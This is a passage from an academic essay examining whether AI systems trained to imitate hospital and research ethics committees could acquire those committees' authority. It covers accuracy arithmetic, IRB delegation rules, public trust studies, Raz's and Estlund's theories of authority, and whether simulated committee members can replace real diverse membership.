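If a committee gives the right verdict in 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases, and a copy agrees with it in 90 per cent, the copy is right in 74 per cent, assuming it is as likely to disagree with the committee when the committee is right as when it is wrong. Of 100 cases, the committee gets 80 right, and the copy agrees with it in 72 of those. The committee gets the other 20 wrong, and the copy disagrees with it in 2 of them, which makes the copy right because there are only two possible answers.

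In general, if the committee is right with probability *a* and the copy matches it with probability *m*, the copy is right with probability

$$am + (1-a)(1-m)$$

The copy is right less often than the committee by (1 − m)(2a − 1), where a is the committee's accuracy and m is the rate at which the copy agrees with it. Here the difference is 0.1 × 0.6, or six percentage points. A copy of the copy, again with 90 per cent agreement, would be right about 69 per cent of the time. If the committee is right only half the time, so is the copy, whatever its rate of agreement.

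How often the copy is right depends heavily on where the ten mismatches fall. It would be right in only 70 cases if they all fell on verdicts the committee got right, and in 90 if they all fell on the committee's mistakes. A model trained on hundreds of decisions might not repeat the committee's occasional careless verdicts, and so improve on it. But it might also get cases wrong that the committee got right, because it lacks facts that never reach the file, such as what members learned from talking to the daughter in the ventilator case.

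A physician who already has the committee's verdict gains nothing by also asking the copy. The two agree in 90 cases and are right in 72 of those, or 80 per cent, the same rate as the committee alone. When they disagree, the committee is right eight times out of ten. An adviser who was also right in 74 per cent of cases, but whose mistakes were independent of the committee's, would be much more useful. When that adviser and the committee agreed, their verdict would be right about 92 per cent of the time. The copy is useful mainly when no committee verdict is available, for instance in the middle of the night.

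Nobody has measured either percentage for a real committee and its copy, and the 80 per cent may be impossible to measure if, as Dougherty says, ethics has no independent standard of right and wrong. A hospital could establish that a system matches its committee nine times out of ten and still not know how often either is right. But someone with good grounds for trusting the committee has somewhat weaker grounds for trusting the copy, and in this limited sense the authority to advise passes to the copy. The copy loses this authority if the committee proves unreliable, or if new cases differ from those used to check the match.

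A system does not gain a committee's authority by copying its decisions. A retired member who knew her colleagues well might predict 90 per cent of their verdicts, but she would still have no vote. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) describe a person with an excellent investment record who would manage an impulsive friend's money better than the friend does, but has no right to manage it. They use the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who exercises power, how they exercise it and for what ends. Accuracy concerns how power is exercised, so it does not explain why one decision-maker rather than another should have that power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that assuming a system is legitimate because it pursues the right objectives "mistakes performance for authorization".

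It can still be right to act on the verdict of a system that has no authority to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate but had an overriding reason to enforce its laws against murder. Similarly, a hospital whose committee cannot meet until Monday might be right to follow a system's verdict over the weekend if the alternative were one tired doctor's guess. The emergency would justify the hospital's action without giving the daughter any duty to go along with it.

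### Delegation

The hospital might try to fill this gap by having the committee authorise the system. Committees already delegate some of their work. The clearest example in the United States is expedited review, in which one person can approve a study on behalf of an entire IRB. The rule is 45 CFR 46.110, reproduced in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

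Expedited review covers types of research on a federal list, unless the reviewer finds that a study involves more than minimal risk. It also covers minor changes to research the board has already approved, and some exempt research that needs only a limited check. The chair may carry out the review or designate one or more experienced reviewers "from among members of the IRB". A designee has all the board's powers except the power to disapprove a study. The University of Missouri–Kansas City's policy, *Expedited Review*, requires a reviewer who would have disapproved a study to refer it to the full board. The board must keep all its members informed of what designees approve, and the head of the federal agency concerned can suspend or end a board's use of the procedure.

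This is delegation of authority to decide, since the designee can approve a study without any other member's agreement. But under the present text a machine could not be a designee. The designee has to be a member, and the board must keep a list of its members that gives their names, degrees, experience and any employment or other relationship with the institution. The sections on membership don't explicitly require members to be human, but they imply it, for example by mentioning members' race, gender and family ties. The Commerce Department's version of the rule, as eCFR showed it in July 2026, has the same wording on designees. The role closest to what software could do is that of the outside specialist, who may help with a review but not vote.

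Requiring the designee to be a board member makes sense because the institution has already appointed her to the board, and the chair's designation lets her exercise alone a power that she otherwise shares with her colleagues. The chair cannot give that power to an outsider. So if a board announced that it had authorised an imitation system to approve research, the announcement would have no legal effect.

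If regulators changed the rule to admit software on the same terms, the system could approve a study or send it to the full board. People on the board could correct its mistaken objections, but its mistaken approvals would stand unless a member noticed them in the reports of approved studies. This imbalance is tolerable with a human designee because the studies are low-risk. But the reviewer also judges whether a study's risk is minimal, so the system would decide which studies it could approve. If it underestimated a study's danger, that one error would both keep the study from the full board and lead the system to approve it.

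In 2015, US regulators proposed an official software tool that would use a researcher's answers to questions about a study to classify it as exempt, not exempt or in need of an experienced reviewer. *Unpacking the NPRM*, from PRIM&R, an association of research ethics professionals, describes the proposal. *HHS issues final rule for research common rule changes* reports that the final rule left out the tool, along with other items that the agencies had not yet put forward. The omission is therefore weak evidence that they objected to automated verdicts. The National Institutes of Health offers researchers a similar online questionnaire but, according to Advarra's *NIH Decision Tool Updated to Incorporate Revised Common Rule*, warns that it "should not be used as the sole determination of exemption".

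If the 2015 tool had become law, its verdicts would have had authority because the federal government gave it to them, whether or not the tool resembled an IRB. A simple questionnaire would have had as much authority as a language model trained on thousands of past decisions. An authorised system that imitates a committee would likewise get its authority from whoever was entitled to write the rule, and its likeness to the committee would matter only as a reason for writing it.

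Clinical committees have less authority to delegate. A committee that can only advise the physician and the daughter may ask a system to advise them instead, but it cannot give the system a power over them that the committee lacks.

### Acceptance

People often defer to a source they trust without asking who authorised it. If patients, families and doctors came to trust a system that imitates the committee, the hospital might argue that the system had acquired the committee's standing in practice.

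The recent evidence on trust concerns chatbots that give moral advice to individuals. For *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people, asking them to read moral dilemmas relevant to young adults and imagine consulting a chatbot about them. Respondents who saw chatbots as more autonomous and intentional also tended to credit them with more moral ability. Those who found chatbots more humanlike or lifelike also rated their moral ability higher, but only to the extent that they saw them as autonomous. Perceived likeability and intelligence were directly associated with higher moral ratings and had no significant link to perceived autonomy.

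The researchers did not vary the chatbots' features, so the survey cannot show which impression causes which. People who already trust a chatbot's moral advice may come to like it for that reason. If likeability does increase trust, that undermines the acceptance argument, because a pleasant manner does not give a system the right to decide. Liew and colleagues also cite studies in which people rated language models' moral answers above those of laypeople and even professional ethicists, and suggest that polished, empathetic wording may explain these ratings better than the quality of the reasoning does.

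An older experiment shows how such ratings can arise. A machine passes a Moral Turing Test if people cannot tell its moral statements from a human's, and it passes the comparative version if they judge its statements at least as moral. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried modified forms of both tests on 286 American adults. They asked participants to read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A university student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other, but the researchers did not mention a machine until the participants had rated the passages.

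The participants rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students, though no more compassionate. On average, they also agreed with GPT-4 in about two more pairs out of ten than with the student. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. Only seven people guessed without prompting that some passages had a non-human author. Once the researchers revealed this, however, 80 per cent of participants picked out GPT-4's passage in more than half of the pairs, so it failed the other test. Most participants said the differences they had noticed included word choice and length.

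The students were a weak stand-in for an ethics committee. The researchers chose the best answers from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who had each written a few sentences. GPT-4's passages were also somewhat longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. The cases included armed robbery, which few people need a committee to judge wrong. Newer models might well earn higher ratings, but the participants' attitudes are as relevant as their ratings. They were relatively unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, so people can evidently admire a machine's moral reasoning without wanting it as an adviser, let alone as a judge.

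Neither study measured whether people thought a chatbot was entitled to decide anything. A finding that they did would be evidence only of perceived legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt observe that the public regarded Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated systems, because people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day, software seems objective, and companies often keep its workings secret.

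Human committees cannot rely on acceptance either. Heitman reports that most patients and relatives do not know their hospital's committee exists, so they cannot have meaningfully accepted its authority. Acceptance still has practical value, because a system that nobody trusts will not be used for long. Stone and Mittelstadt also note that the need for public support can push institutions to behave better.

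Actual consent is a stronger basis for authority than trust. If the daughter and the physician both agreed in advance to abide by a system's verdict, they would have some obligation to do so, as parties to a dispute do when they agree to arbitration. That obligation would come from their agreement, and would be just as strong if the system had never learned from a committee. But Stone and Mittelstadt argue that consent must be informed and voluntary, and that it can legitimise automated decisions only when the stakes are low. Few relatives could understand the system well enough to give informed consent. The daughter also has no reasonable alternative if no other hospital will take her father. People with less money tend to have fewer alternatives, so they would be subject to the system most often and their consent would mean the least.

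### Perfect prediction

Suppose the system always gives the verdict the committee would have given. It is then exactly as accurate as the committee, and the affected people get the same result either way, so they have no obvious grounds for complaint.

Stone and Mittelstadt describe theories on which power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends and no feasible alternative would do better. Under such a theory, a perfect copy of the committee that worked faster and cost less would have at least as good a claim to legitimacy as the committee.

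On the opposing view, legitimacy depends partly on how a decision was made. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar separates the justification of a decision's content from the justification of the procedure and of the person who decides. Showing that a decision was permissible addresses only its content. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he adds that the people who exercise power in an institution should be those with the authority to do so there, and that this matters more as the institution becomes more important in people's lives. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, discusses a definition on which a state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce commands "owing to the process by which they were produced". On this definition, two identical verdicts can differ in legitimacy if different processes produced them.

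A definition cannot settle the matter, since a defender of the machine could reject it. But ordinary institutions treat predictions and decisions differently. A pollster who could forecast every election perfectly would still have no authority to fill seats. A researcher who starts a study because a flawless program predicts approval has broken the rules, even though the board would have approved it. She would also have broken them if she had started because the board's chair privately told her that the vote was a formality.

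Regulators could change the rules to let a prediction count as an approval, as a defender might reply. The system would then have authority because the regulators had authorised it, so this reply relies on the argument from delegation rather than the argument from prediction.

The hospital would also have trouble knowing that the prediction was perfect, because it can check the system against the committee only while the committee is still deciding cases. Committees also change as members retire, new members join and hard cases change members' minds. Five years after the system replaced the committee, it might still reproduce the original members' judgement but differ from the committee the hospital would have had by then.

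### Earning authority instead of inheriting it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a well-developed version of the idea that good results can justify authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he considers what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that the role of authorities is to help people act on reasons they already have. A doctor, for example, already has reason to respect her patient's wishes and avoid pointless suffering. Someone has authority over her in these matters if she would act on those reasons better by following that person's directives than by relying on her own judgement, and if acting on the right reasons is more important there than deciding for herself. She should then let the authority's directives replace her own weighing of the reasons. In a passage that Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't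 give you a right*, Raz insists that a directive is not just one more reason to add to the others.

On Raz's view, the copy that is right in 74 per cent of cases could have authority over some people. A doctor who is right in only 60 per cent when she decides alone would do better to follow it. A colleague who is right in 85 per cent would do worse, so the copy would have no authority over him. Neither would the committee, at 80 per cent, leaving aside any benefit of having everyone follow one procedure. The copy would not owe its authority to the committee, since it would have just as much if its makers had reached 74 per cent without seeing a committee's files. An AI system could therefore gain authority on this view without inheriting any from a committee.

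Such authority would be difficult to earn in ethics, because people need some way to tell that the system does better than they do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which applies Raz's account to AI far more capable than people, notes that they need not understand an authority's reasoning if they can assess its track record, but that the account applies only where they can still judge the authority's performance for themselves. A hospital would want the committee's help in deciding whether withdrawing a ventilator is right, and it cannot check that judgment in the same way that it can check whether a system's prognoses come true.

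Viehoff raises a related difficulty in *Authority and Expertise*. If people find it no easier to identify what a reliable expert requires of them than to assess the reasons themselves, the expert's directives don't help them. In a society with many moral outlooks, citizens who have reason to follow an expert may have reason to follow different ones. The daughter might reasonably trust a priest on the value of her father's life, while the neurologist trusts a secular ethicist. Neither has an obvious reason to treat the same machine as the expert. The daughter might also think that having the family make this decision matters more than getting the best answer, in which case Raz's other condition also fails.

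An IRB's authority is legal. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which draws on Raz to discuss law written with generative AI, treats legal authority as dependent on the norms of a particular legal system. No matter how reliably a system imitated an IRB, its refusals would not legally bind researchers until a regulation made them binding.

The political philosopher David Estlund denies that reliability alone can confer authority. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but he calls it the expert/boss fallacy to conclude that they may therefore rule. He replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), he explained that the argument lacks a premise connecting expertise with authority. He was responding to the economist Bryan Caplan,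 who thought that people with economic expertise might deserve more political power. Estlund answered that even if the economists were right, it would be unjustified to expect everyone to accept their rule, because some reasonable citizens could doubt that they were right.

Caplan was not persuaded, and in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) he wrote that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than the majority's "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's standard was close to circular. Under that standard, expertise justifies political authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, though not to literally everyone. Estlund did accept some authority as legitimate, and in *On Bosses* (2006) he said that some bosses can answer his question satisfactorily. Caplan's suspicion has some merit, since much depends on whose objections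 count as reasonable, but it does not show that expertise alone justifies authority. Majority rule at least gives each voter an equal say, which an expert who claims power on the basis of knowledge alone cannot offer.

Estlund's objection applies to human committees too. Reasonable people disagree about whether life without consciousness is worth prolonging, so few would accept that any seven hospital appointees are experts on it. A research board does not need to claim such expertise, because its power comes from legislation, and a clinical committee can avoid the claim by only giving advice. Anyone who argued that an imitation system has authority to decide because it is accurate would be making the argument that Estlund rejects.

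Raz and Estlund disagree more about coercion than about advice. Estlund could agree that a doctor is foolish to ignore a system she knows to be more reliable than herself, but he would deny that this makes her disobedient or gives anyone the right to force her to comply. The dispute therefore matters more for an IRB than for a clinical committee. Estlund has the better case on IRBs, because a researcher must obey the board even when she is the better judge of the science, and Raz's test alone has trouble explaining why. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* similarly argues that the test does not capture the conditions under which democratic authorities are legitimate.

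### Whether automation creates new power

A hospital might respond that the system needs no authority of its own, because the software only helps the committee use the powers it already has.

Stone and Mittelstadt accept part of this answer. An employer who may lawfully hire and fire needs no further justification for using software to do so, provided that the power stays the same. But they argue that automation often creates a new power relationship, by giving new people power over a decision or giving existing decision-makers a different kind of power. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to assess defendants before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state, and judges began to rely on risk scores that were hard to examine. In their view, both changes needed justification, even though the judges'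 power to detain people was already legitimate.

Someone has to decide how readily an imitation system sends studies to the full board. A low threshold makes researchers wait longer, while a high one exposes participants to more risk. Reasonable people will disagree about the right balance. Board members who voted on it would have been appointed under the board's rules, unlike an engineer at the company that supplies the system. If hundreds of hospitals bought the same system, that engineer's choice would affect more patients than a single committee's would. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) calls relationships between people and AI "layered" because the provider is a third party that shapes how the system treats its users.

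The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for broader and deeper public participation in the governance of AI, partly because he thinks they rest on weak grounds. As Stone and Mittelstadt report his argument, AI creates no new need for legitimation, either because institutions use it within systems that are already coercive or because it does not make coercion more pervasive. They reply that he has misunderstood the problem, because coercion could stay the same while the people who exercise it change, and the new people would still need to be entitled to their power.

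Himmelreich's argument is most convincing for an IRB that runs its own system and makes every decision itself. The board could already stop a study, and a researcher it turns down faces no more coercion than before. Stone and Mittelstadt would still ask whether the members judge each study or merely sign what the software drafts, since a substantially different process can also create a new relationship. Their criterion needs some limit, because otherwise a new filing system would count as a new form of power. A sensible limit would be to count only changes that existing rules do not cover. The rules for appointing members cover a new board member, for example, but not a supplier who adjusts the system's thresholds.

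For clinical committees, Himmelreich's own reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. A hospital that required doctors to follow a system's verdicts would introduce coercion where there had been little, and both sides would then have reason to demand a justification.

Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which people have an equal influence over how automated systems make decisions. Few clinical committees would meet that standard, since patients and families do not vote on their members. But Stone and Mittelstadt also hold that the appropriate way to legitimise power depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome it is to legitimise. A committee that only advises may therefore need much less authorisation than a machine whose verdicts doctors have to follow.

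## Diverse membership and whether it can be simulated

Membership seems to be the easiest part of an ethics committee to simulate. Mirror's designers created a doctor, a lawyer and a "social representative" by writing a description of each. Whether these simulated members can serve the same purpose as real ones depends on why committees need a mixed membership.

### What the rules require

The US federal regulation *IRB membership* (2020), 45 CFR 46.107, requires an institutional review board (IRB) to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with science, at least one must be mainly concerned with something else, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution and no immediate relative with such a tie. One person can be both the nonscientist and the outside member, so four of a university's own scientists and a lawyer from the town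 would satisfy these minimums. The regulation also mentions race, gender and cultural background but sets no quotas.

If a board often reviews research on vulnerable people, such as those with impaired decision-making, the institution must consider appointing someone who knows about them and has worked with them. A psychiatrist who treats dementia would qualify, and the rule does not require a patient's relative. For research in prisons, however, a separate section requires the board to include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative.

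China's 2023 rules on research in medicine and the life sciences, which Mirror's designers followed, require an ethics committee to have at least seven members, not all of one sex. The rules also call for the same mix of backgrounds that Mirror's agents have.

Clinical ethics committees often have no rule requiring diverse membership. Italy has no national law on these committees. When its National Bioethics Committee recommended who should sit on them in children's hospitals, *The Motion of the Italian National Bioethics Committee on Aggressive Treatment* objected that the list left out physiotherapists, psychologists, social workers and representatives of citizens.

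Under the US rule, diversity is meant to make review more complete and to make others respect the board's advice. The first aim concerns knowledge and the second perceived legitimacy. A mixed membership might also represent the people affected by the board's decisions, or show them respect by giving them a seat. One appointment can achieve some of these aims without the others. *Ethics Committees Are Adding Community Members* describes a hospital committee that invited the chief medical officer of a local healthcare group for homeless people to join as a community member. She presumably knows a lot about what happens to homeless patients after they leave hospital. But nothing suggests that homeless people chose her, and her appointment did not give any of them a seat.

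### Knowledge

*Ethics Committees Need Successful Recruitment Tactics* describes a committee discussing why its hospital had requested a disproportionate number of ethics consultations for Black patients. One member, who belonged to a racial minority, asked whether the real problem was that white and Hispanic patients were not getting the consultations they needed. Trevor Bibler, the ethicist who tells the story, doubts that this is the best explanation, but he valued the question and is not sure where the conversation would have gone without it.

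A model trained only on the committee's past verdicts would probably not have raised this question, because verdicts leave out most of what the members wondered about. A general model told to list possible explanations might well have raised it. A suggestion's value doesn't depend on who makes it, so if diversity is only a way to get more suggestions, a machine can help. Mirror, for example, warned that a family study might reveal who a child's father was. But machines also miss things. None of the ten machine reviews of the TikTok and YouTube proposal raised the question of whether it counted as research on human subjects.

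Sanchez-Noboa, who sits on a New York hospital's clinical ethics committee, writes in *The Community Becomes the Ethics Committee* that ethics is also found in church basements and in living rooms where grandmothers talk about their final wishes. People rarely write those conversations down, so a model has little chance to learn from them. A committee member who has taken part in them may notice that her neighbours would misunderstand a word in a consent form.

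Having several members also helps because they make different mistakes. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and each of five members has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If five simulated members run on one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single member. If they all give one shared answer in half the cases and judge independently in the others, the figure is about 77 per cent.

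Role descriptions may make simulated members' mistakes less alike, and a designer could also run each member on a different company's model. That might not help much, since different models agreed with one another far more often than physicians did in the study by Soffer and colleagues. Human committees also have this problem to some degree. Five doctors who trained in the same hospital probably overlook some of the same things, which is a practical reason to appoint an outsider.

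### Representation

People can know a great deal about a group without representing it. *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that communities that research might harm should have the power to protect their interests in its design and conduct. Accurately predicting a community's objections does not give the community that power. If a simulated patient objects to a study, someone else decides whether the objection counts. Real patients cannot instruct or replace the simulation, and they may never find out what it said on their behalf.

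The forecasts also have known faults. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) reports studies in which four language models answered questions as members of particular groups. The studies compared these answers with those of real people, covering 16 demographic identities and 3,200 participants. The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine a group's members would say than to what the members said. The researchers trace this to the training text, which rarely identifies its authors. A model may therefore learn how blind people talk partly from sighted people's ideas about them.

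The models also flattened the groups, giving answers that varied less than those of real members. The researchers found ways to use the models that reduced both faults but did not remove them. The 2026 kidney experiments showed a similar narrowing in the population as a whole.

Flattening is a serious fault on an ethics committee because members of a group often disagree about the question the committee is considering. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in the ventilator patient's congregation would accept withdrawal in his condition and 40 would refuse it. A system that always gave the majority view when speaking as a member would make the congregation appear unanimous. The patient might have been one of the 40, as his daughter believes.

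Models predict people's views better when they have information about individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to interview over a thousand Americans for about two hours each. They then gave a model each person's transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person. The model reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Its accuracy also varied less across racial and political groups than that of a model that had only demographic descriptions. A hospital could therefore forecast its patients' views better if it interviewed some of them first, but it could also ask one of those patients to join the committee.

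### Respect

When an institution gives someone a seat on its ethics committee, it treats her as a person whose judgement counts. Simulating a member doesn't do this, because nobody receives the seat. If a hospital simulated a disabled member while disabled people nearby were willing to serve, those people could reasonably feel insulted, even if the simulation was accurate.

This objection is weaker when the people concerned could not serve anyway. Infants and unconscious patients cannot sit on committees, so a simulation meant to express their interests would not take a seat from them. It would compete with the relatives, nurses and advocates who now speak for them, and the hospital would have to decide whose account of the patient's interests was most accurate, which is again a question about knowledge.

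Giving an outsider a real seat can also be an empty gesture. One outsider on a board of nine has one vote and may say little in a room full of doctors. But unlike a simulated outsider, she can complain about this, resign or tell a newspaper.

### Jury learning

The strongest technical reply to these objections uses data from real individuals instead of descriptions of groups. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach, with abusive online comments as its main example. Companies usually train a moderation system on labels from many annotators and settle disagreements by majority vote. If women and Black people see abuse where most annotators do not, the vote discards their labels before training begins.

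Jury learning keeps each label attached to the person who gave it. It estimates how likely a particular annotator is to call a comment abusive, rather than how likely the comment is to count as abusive, as an ordinary model does. The user describes a jury, for instance twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The software draws annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's judgement and combines the predictions. It can show which jurors would dissent and what change in the jury would reverse the result. Gordon and colleagues asked people who work in moderation to design juries. The resulting juries were diverse, and using them changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

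The same method could in principle predict verdicts on research. Suppose 90 per cent of clinicians would approve a study of a disease, but only 30 per cent of patients with the disease would. If the training data come from 80 clinicians and 20 patients, overall support is 78 per cent, and an ordinary model learns to approve the study. Support is 60 per cent on a jury of six clinicians and six patients, and 45 per cent on a jury of three clinicians and nine patients, so the second jury would probably reject the study. The makers of an ordinary model also choose whose opinions count, but they can do so without noticing, by using whatever data they have.

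Someone still has to choose the jury. If the researcher seeking approval chooses it, she can keep changing it until she gets the answer she wants. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the composition in advance, as membership rules do for human boards. The system's authority would then come from the regulator, as with any other delegation.

A more practical obstacle is the shortage of data on individual committee members. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, found that the median ethics service had handled three patient cases in the past year. At that rate, a member who took part in every case for ten years would leave thirty judgements, far too few to predict how she would judge an unusual case. IRBs handle more cases, but their minutes need not record how each member voted. A board that wanted a jury model would probably have to ask its members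 to judge several hundred old protocols privately.

If each simulated juror corresponded to a person who had judged real studies, the model would keep the disagreements within each group, which answers much of the complaint about flattening. But the result would be closer to an opinion poll than to a committee, because the people behind the jurors would not have read the new protocol or had a chance to change their minds about it.

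### Who sits on real committees

These objections to simulated committees also apply to human committees in many hospitals. Fox and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 600 US general hospitals in 2017 and 2018, and 462 took part. They asked who had carried out ethics consultations in the past year, a narrower group than everyone on the committee. On average, 24 per cent were physicians and 23 per cent were nurses. Social workers, chaplains and administrators made up about 10 per cent each. Only 4.1 per cent were lay people, 2.8 per cent were philosophers and 2.0 per cent were people described as ethicists.

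Most consultations also involve only part of a committee. In 65.1 per cent of hospitals with an active service, a small team usually handled cases, while 18.6 per cent usually relied on a single consultant and 16.3 per cent on the full committee. The share that relied on one consultant had doubled since a similar survey in 2000. In hospitals with at least 400 beds, individual consultants handled nearly half of all cases. A family at a large hospital may therefore get the advice of only one person, however diverse the committee is.

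There is less information on race. Relias Media's *Many Ethics Committees Are Not Following AAP Guidance* reports a survey of 117 leaders of ethics services at US children's hospitals. Sixty-five per cent said that their committee did not reflect the racial and ethnic diversity of the population it served, and 67 per cent had no plan to change this. The leaders were judging their own committees, so the true figures could be worse. In Relias Media's *How to Create a Truly Diverse Ethics Committee*, the bioethicist Peter Clark says that most committees have no members from a racial or ethnic minority, but he is reporting his own observations.

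Committees elsewhere have similar gaps. *An eight-year follow-up national study* (2007) found that Japanese hospital ethics committees had about ten members on average, only one of them from outside, and that 87 per cent of members were men. *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* (2007) covered twelve research committees. On average, 62 per cent of their members were white, compared with about a tenth of the country's population. Membership may have changed since these studies, but *COVID-19 and ethics in action*, a 2026 survey of research committees in 16 African countries, found that most of the members and chairs who replied were physicians, and that nearly a fifth of the members served on committees without a lay person.

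Outsiders often cannot check whether a committee's membership is diverse. *Hospital Ethics Committees in accredited hospitals in Poland* (2021) reports that 30 of the 56 hospitals it covered had published nothing about who was on their ethics teams.

A hospital that rejects an imitation system because it has no real lay member should therefore check whether its own committee has one. Many committees would find that they don't, but they could appoint one, whereas an imitation system can only add another description of such a person.

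### One ethicist instead of a committee

Hilary Mabel of Emory University, Joshua Crites of the Cleveland Clinic and two colleagues think that hospitals that employ professional clinical ethicists should stop relying on ethics committees. These ethicists are trained in ethics consultation and do ethics work full time. Under the proposal, they would have primary responsibility, and the hospital would dissolve any committee that failed minimum standards of effectiveness.

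Their case rests largely on how committees work in practice. Crites says in *Are Ethics Committees Effective?* (2024) that members heard about cases and educated themselves, but often lacked the time or expertise to do much for the rest of the hospital. To revise one policy, his team had to consult 13 committees, some of which met only four times a year. Meetings at seven in the morning or at noon made membership less diverse by keeping out nurses who could not leave their patients and local people who had jobs.

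Wellstar Health System, where Mabel used to work, ended its committees in 2022. It replaced them with regular lectures, a network for interested staff and a group that advises on the ethics programme's strategy. The Cleveland Clinic dissolved the committees at its Ohio hospitals and set up a network of staff "ethics ambassadors" and a parallel group of community members. Ethicists can ask these volunteers to help with a policy or project. More people may take part than before, but professional ethicists still do the bedside consultations, so the added diversity has little direct effect on advice about a particular patient.

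*Letting Go of the Status Quo* (Mabel, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) describes Wellstar's change and reports surveys of former committee members from before and after it. Such surveys can show whether volunteers accept the new arrangement, but patients and families might judge it differently. Neither group's opinion would show whether the advice had improved.

Furlan and Tusino (2025) have each spent more than a decade in regional networks of Italian ethics committees. In *Replacing Ethics Committees*, they agree that many committees work badly, but they blame hospitals for leaving them to semi-volunteers without enough training or time. Mabel and her co-authors had argued that when hospital leaders struggle to see a committee's value, that is a sign the committee is unnecessary or underperforming. Furlan and Tusino think this argument may confuse cause and effect, since no director sees the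 value of a committee that the hospital has failed to support. They predict that an ethicist without proper support would run into the same obstacles.

They also doubt that ethics is like other hospital specialties. A cardiologist knows things about hearts that most people do not, but moral competence is something "that every human being should exercise". They want an expert to support the discussion and sometimes guide it, without taking over responsibility for the answer. They write that before bioethics, individual physicians made nearly all the hard decisions at the bedside, and a hospital that relies on one consultant risks going back to something similar.

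Furlan and Tusino's last worry is the ethicist's independence, since the hospital pays her and she may bring political, religious or philosophical biases. They admit that committees have trouble with independence too, but argue that members from outside the hospital offer a stronger safeguard. They accept that a qualified consultant would do better than a committee that barely functions, and that one consultant may be enough in ordinary cases.

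If one well-trained ethicist can give a family sound advice, as that concession allows, then a committee's authority to advise does not depend on having a diverse membership. Research boards differ because US law gives the power to stop a study to a board of at least five members. In the ventilator case, an ethicist could explain the law, find out what the father valued and help the daughter and the doctors understand each other. She would have no special claim to know whether the father's life was worth prolonging, and if the hospital treated her opinion on that as final, Furlan and Tusino's objection would apply in full.

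The dispute helps the imitation system in one respect, because a hospital that relies on a single ethicist cannot reject a machine merely for offering a single perspective. The hospital could still prefer the ethicist because she can visit the patient, consult the chaplain and answer personally for her advice. Her biases also affect only her own hospital, unlike those of a widely sold system.

Neither side of the dispute supports a simulated panel. A hospital that is satisfied with one competent adviser should test the system as one adviser, and not count agreement among its six characters as six opinions. If the hospital keeps its committee so that people from outside can take part, it has to invite them.

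## Deliberation and the giving of reasons

Hospital ethics committees, including any outside members, meet rather than vote by post because discussion is supposed to achieve things that a vote cannot.

### What discussion adds to a vote

Discussion can combine what committee members know, while a vote combines only their conclusions. Suppose three members in the ventilator case vote by post. All three know two facts that favour withdrawal: the man has been unconscious for five weeks, and a neurologist expects no recovery. Each also knows one fact that counts against withdrawing now. The nurse knows that he was still under sedation when the neurologist examined him. The chaplain knows that he once refused to let doctors stop treating his wife, and the social worker knows that his son has not yet heard the prognosis. Each member sees two reasons for withdrawal and one against, so all three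 vote for it. If they had met and shared what they knew, they would have had two reasons for withdrawal and three against, though their decision should also depend on how much weight each reason has.

Members who meet can also answer one another's objections, change their minds and think of new options, such as the extra week of ventilation that the committee recommended. Finally, members who have to persuade one another must state their reasons, which the losing side can examine. If the committee's reason rests on a mistake about her father, the daughter can point this out, which she couldn't do if she had only a tally of six votes to three.

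### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed an influential account of why it matters that health systems give reasons for their decisions about which treatments to provide. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* traces the account to Daniels's view that theories of justice are too general to settle these decisions, so reasonable people will go on disagreeing about them. Those who lose may still accept that the right people decided in the right way. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to accepting a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial while privately disagreeing with it.

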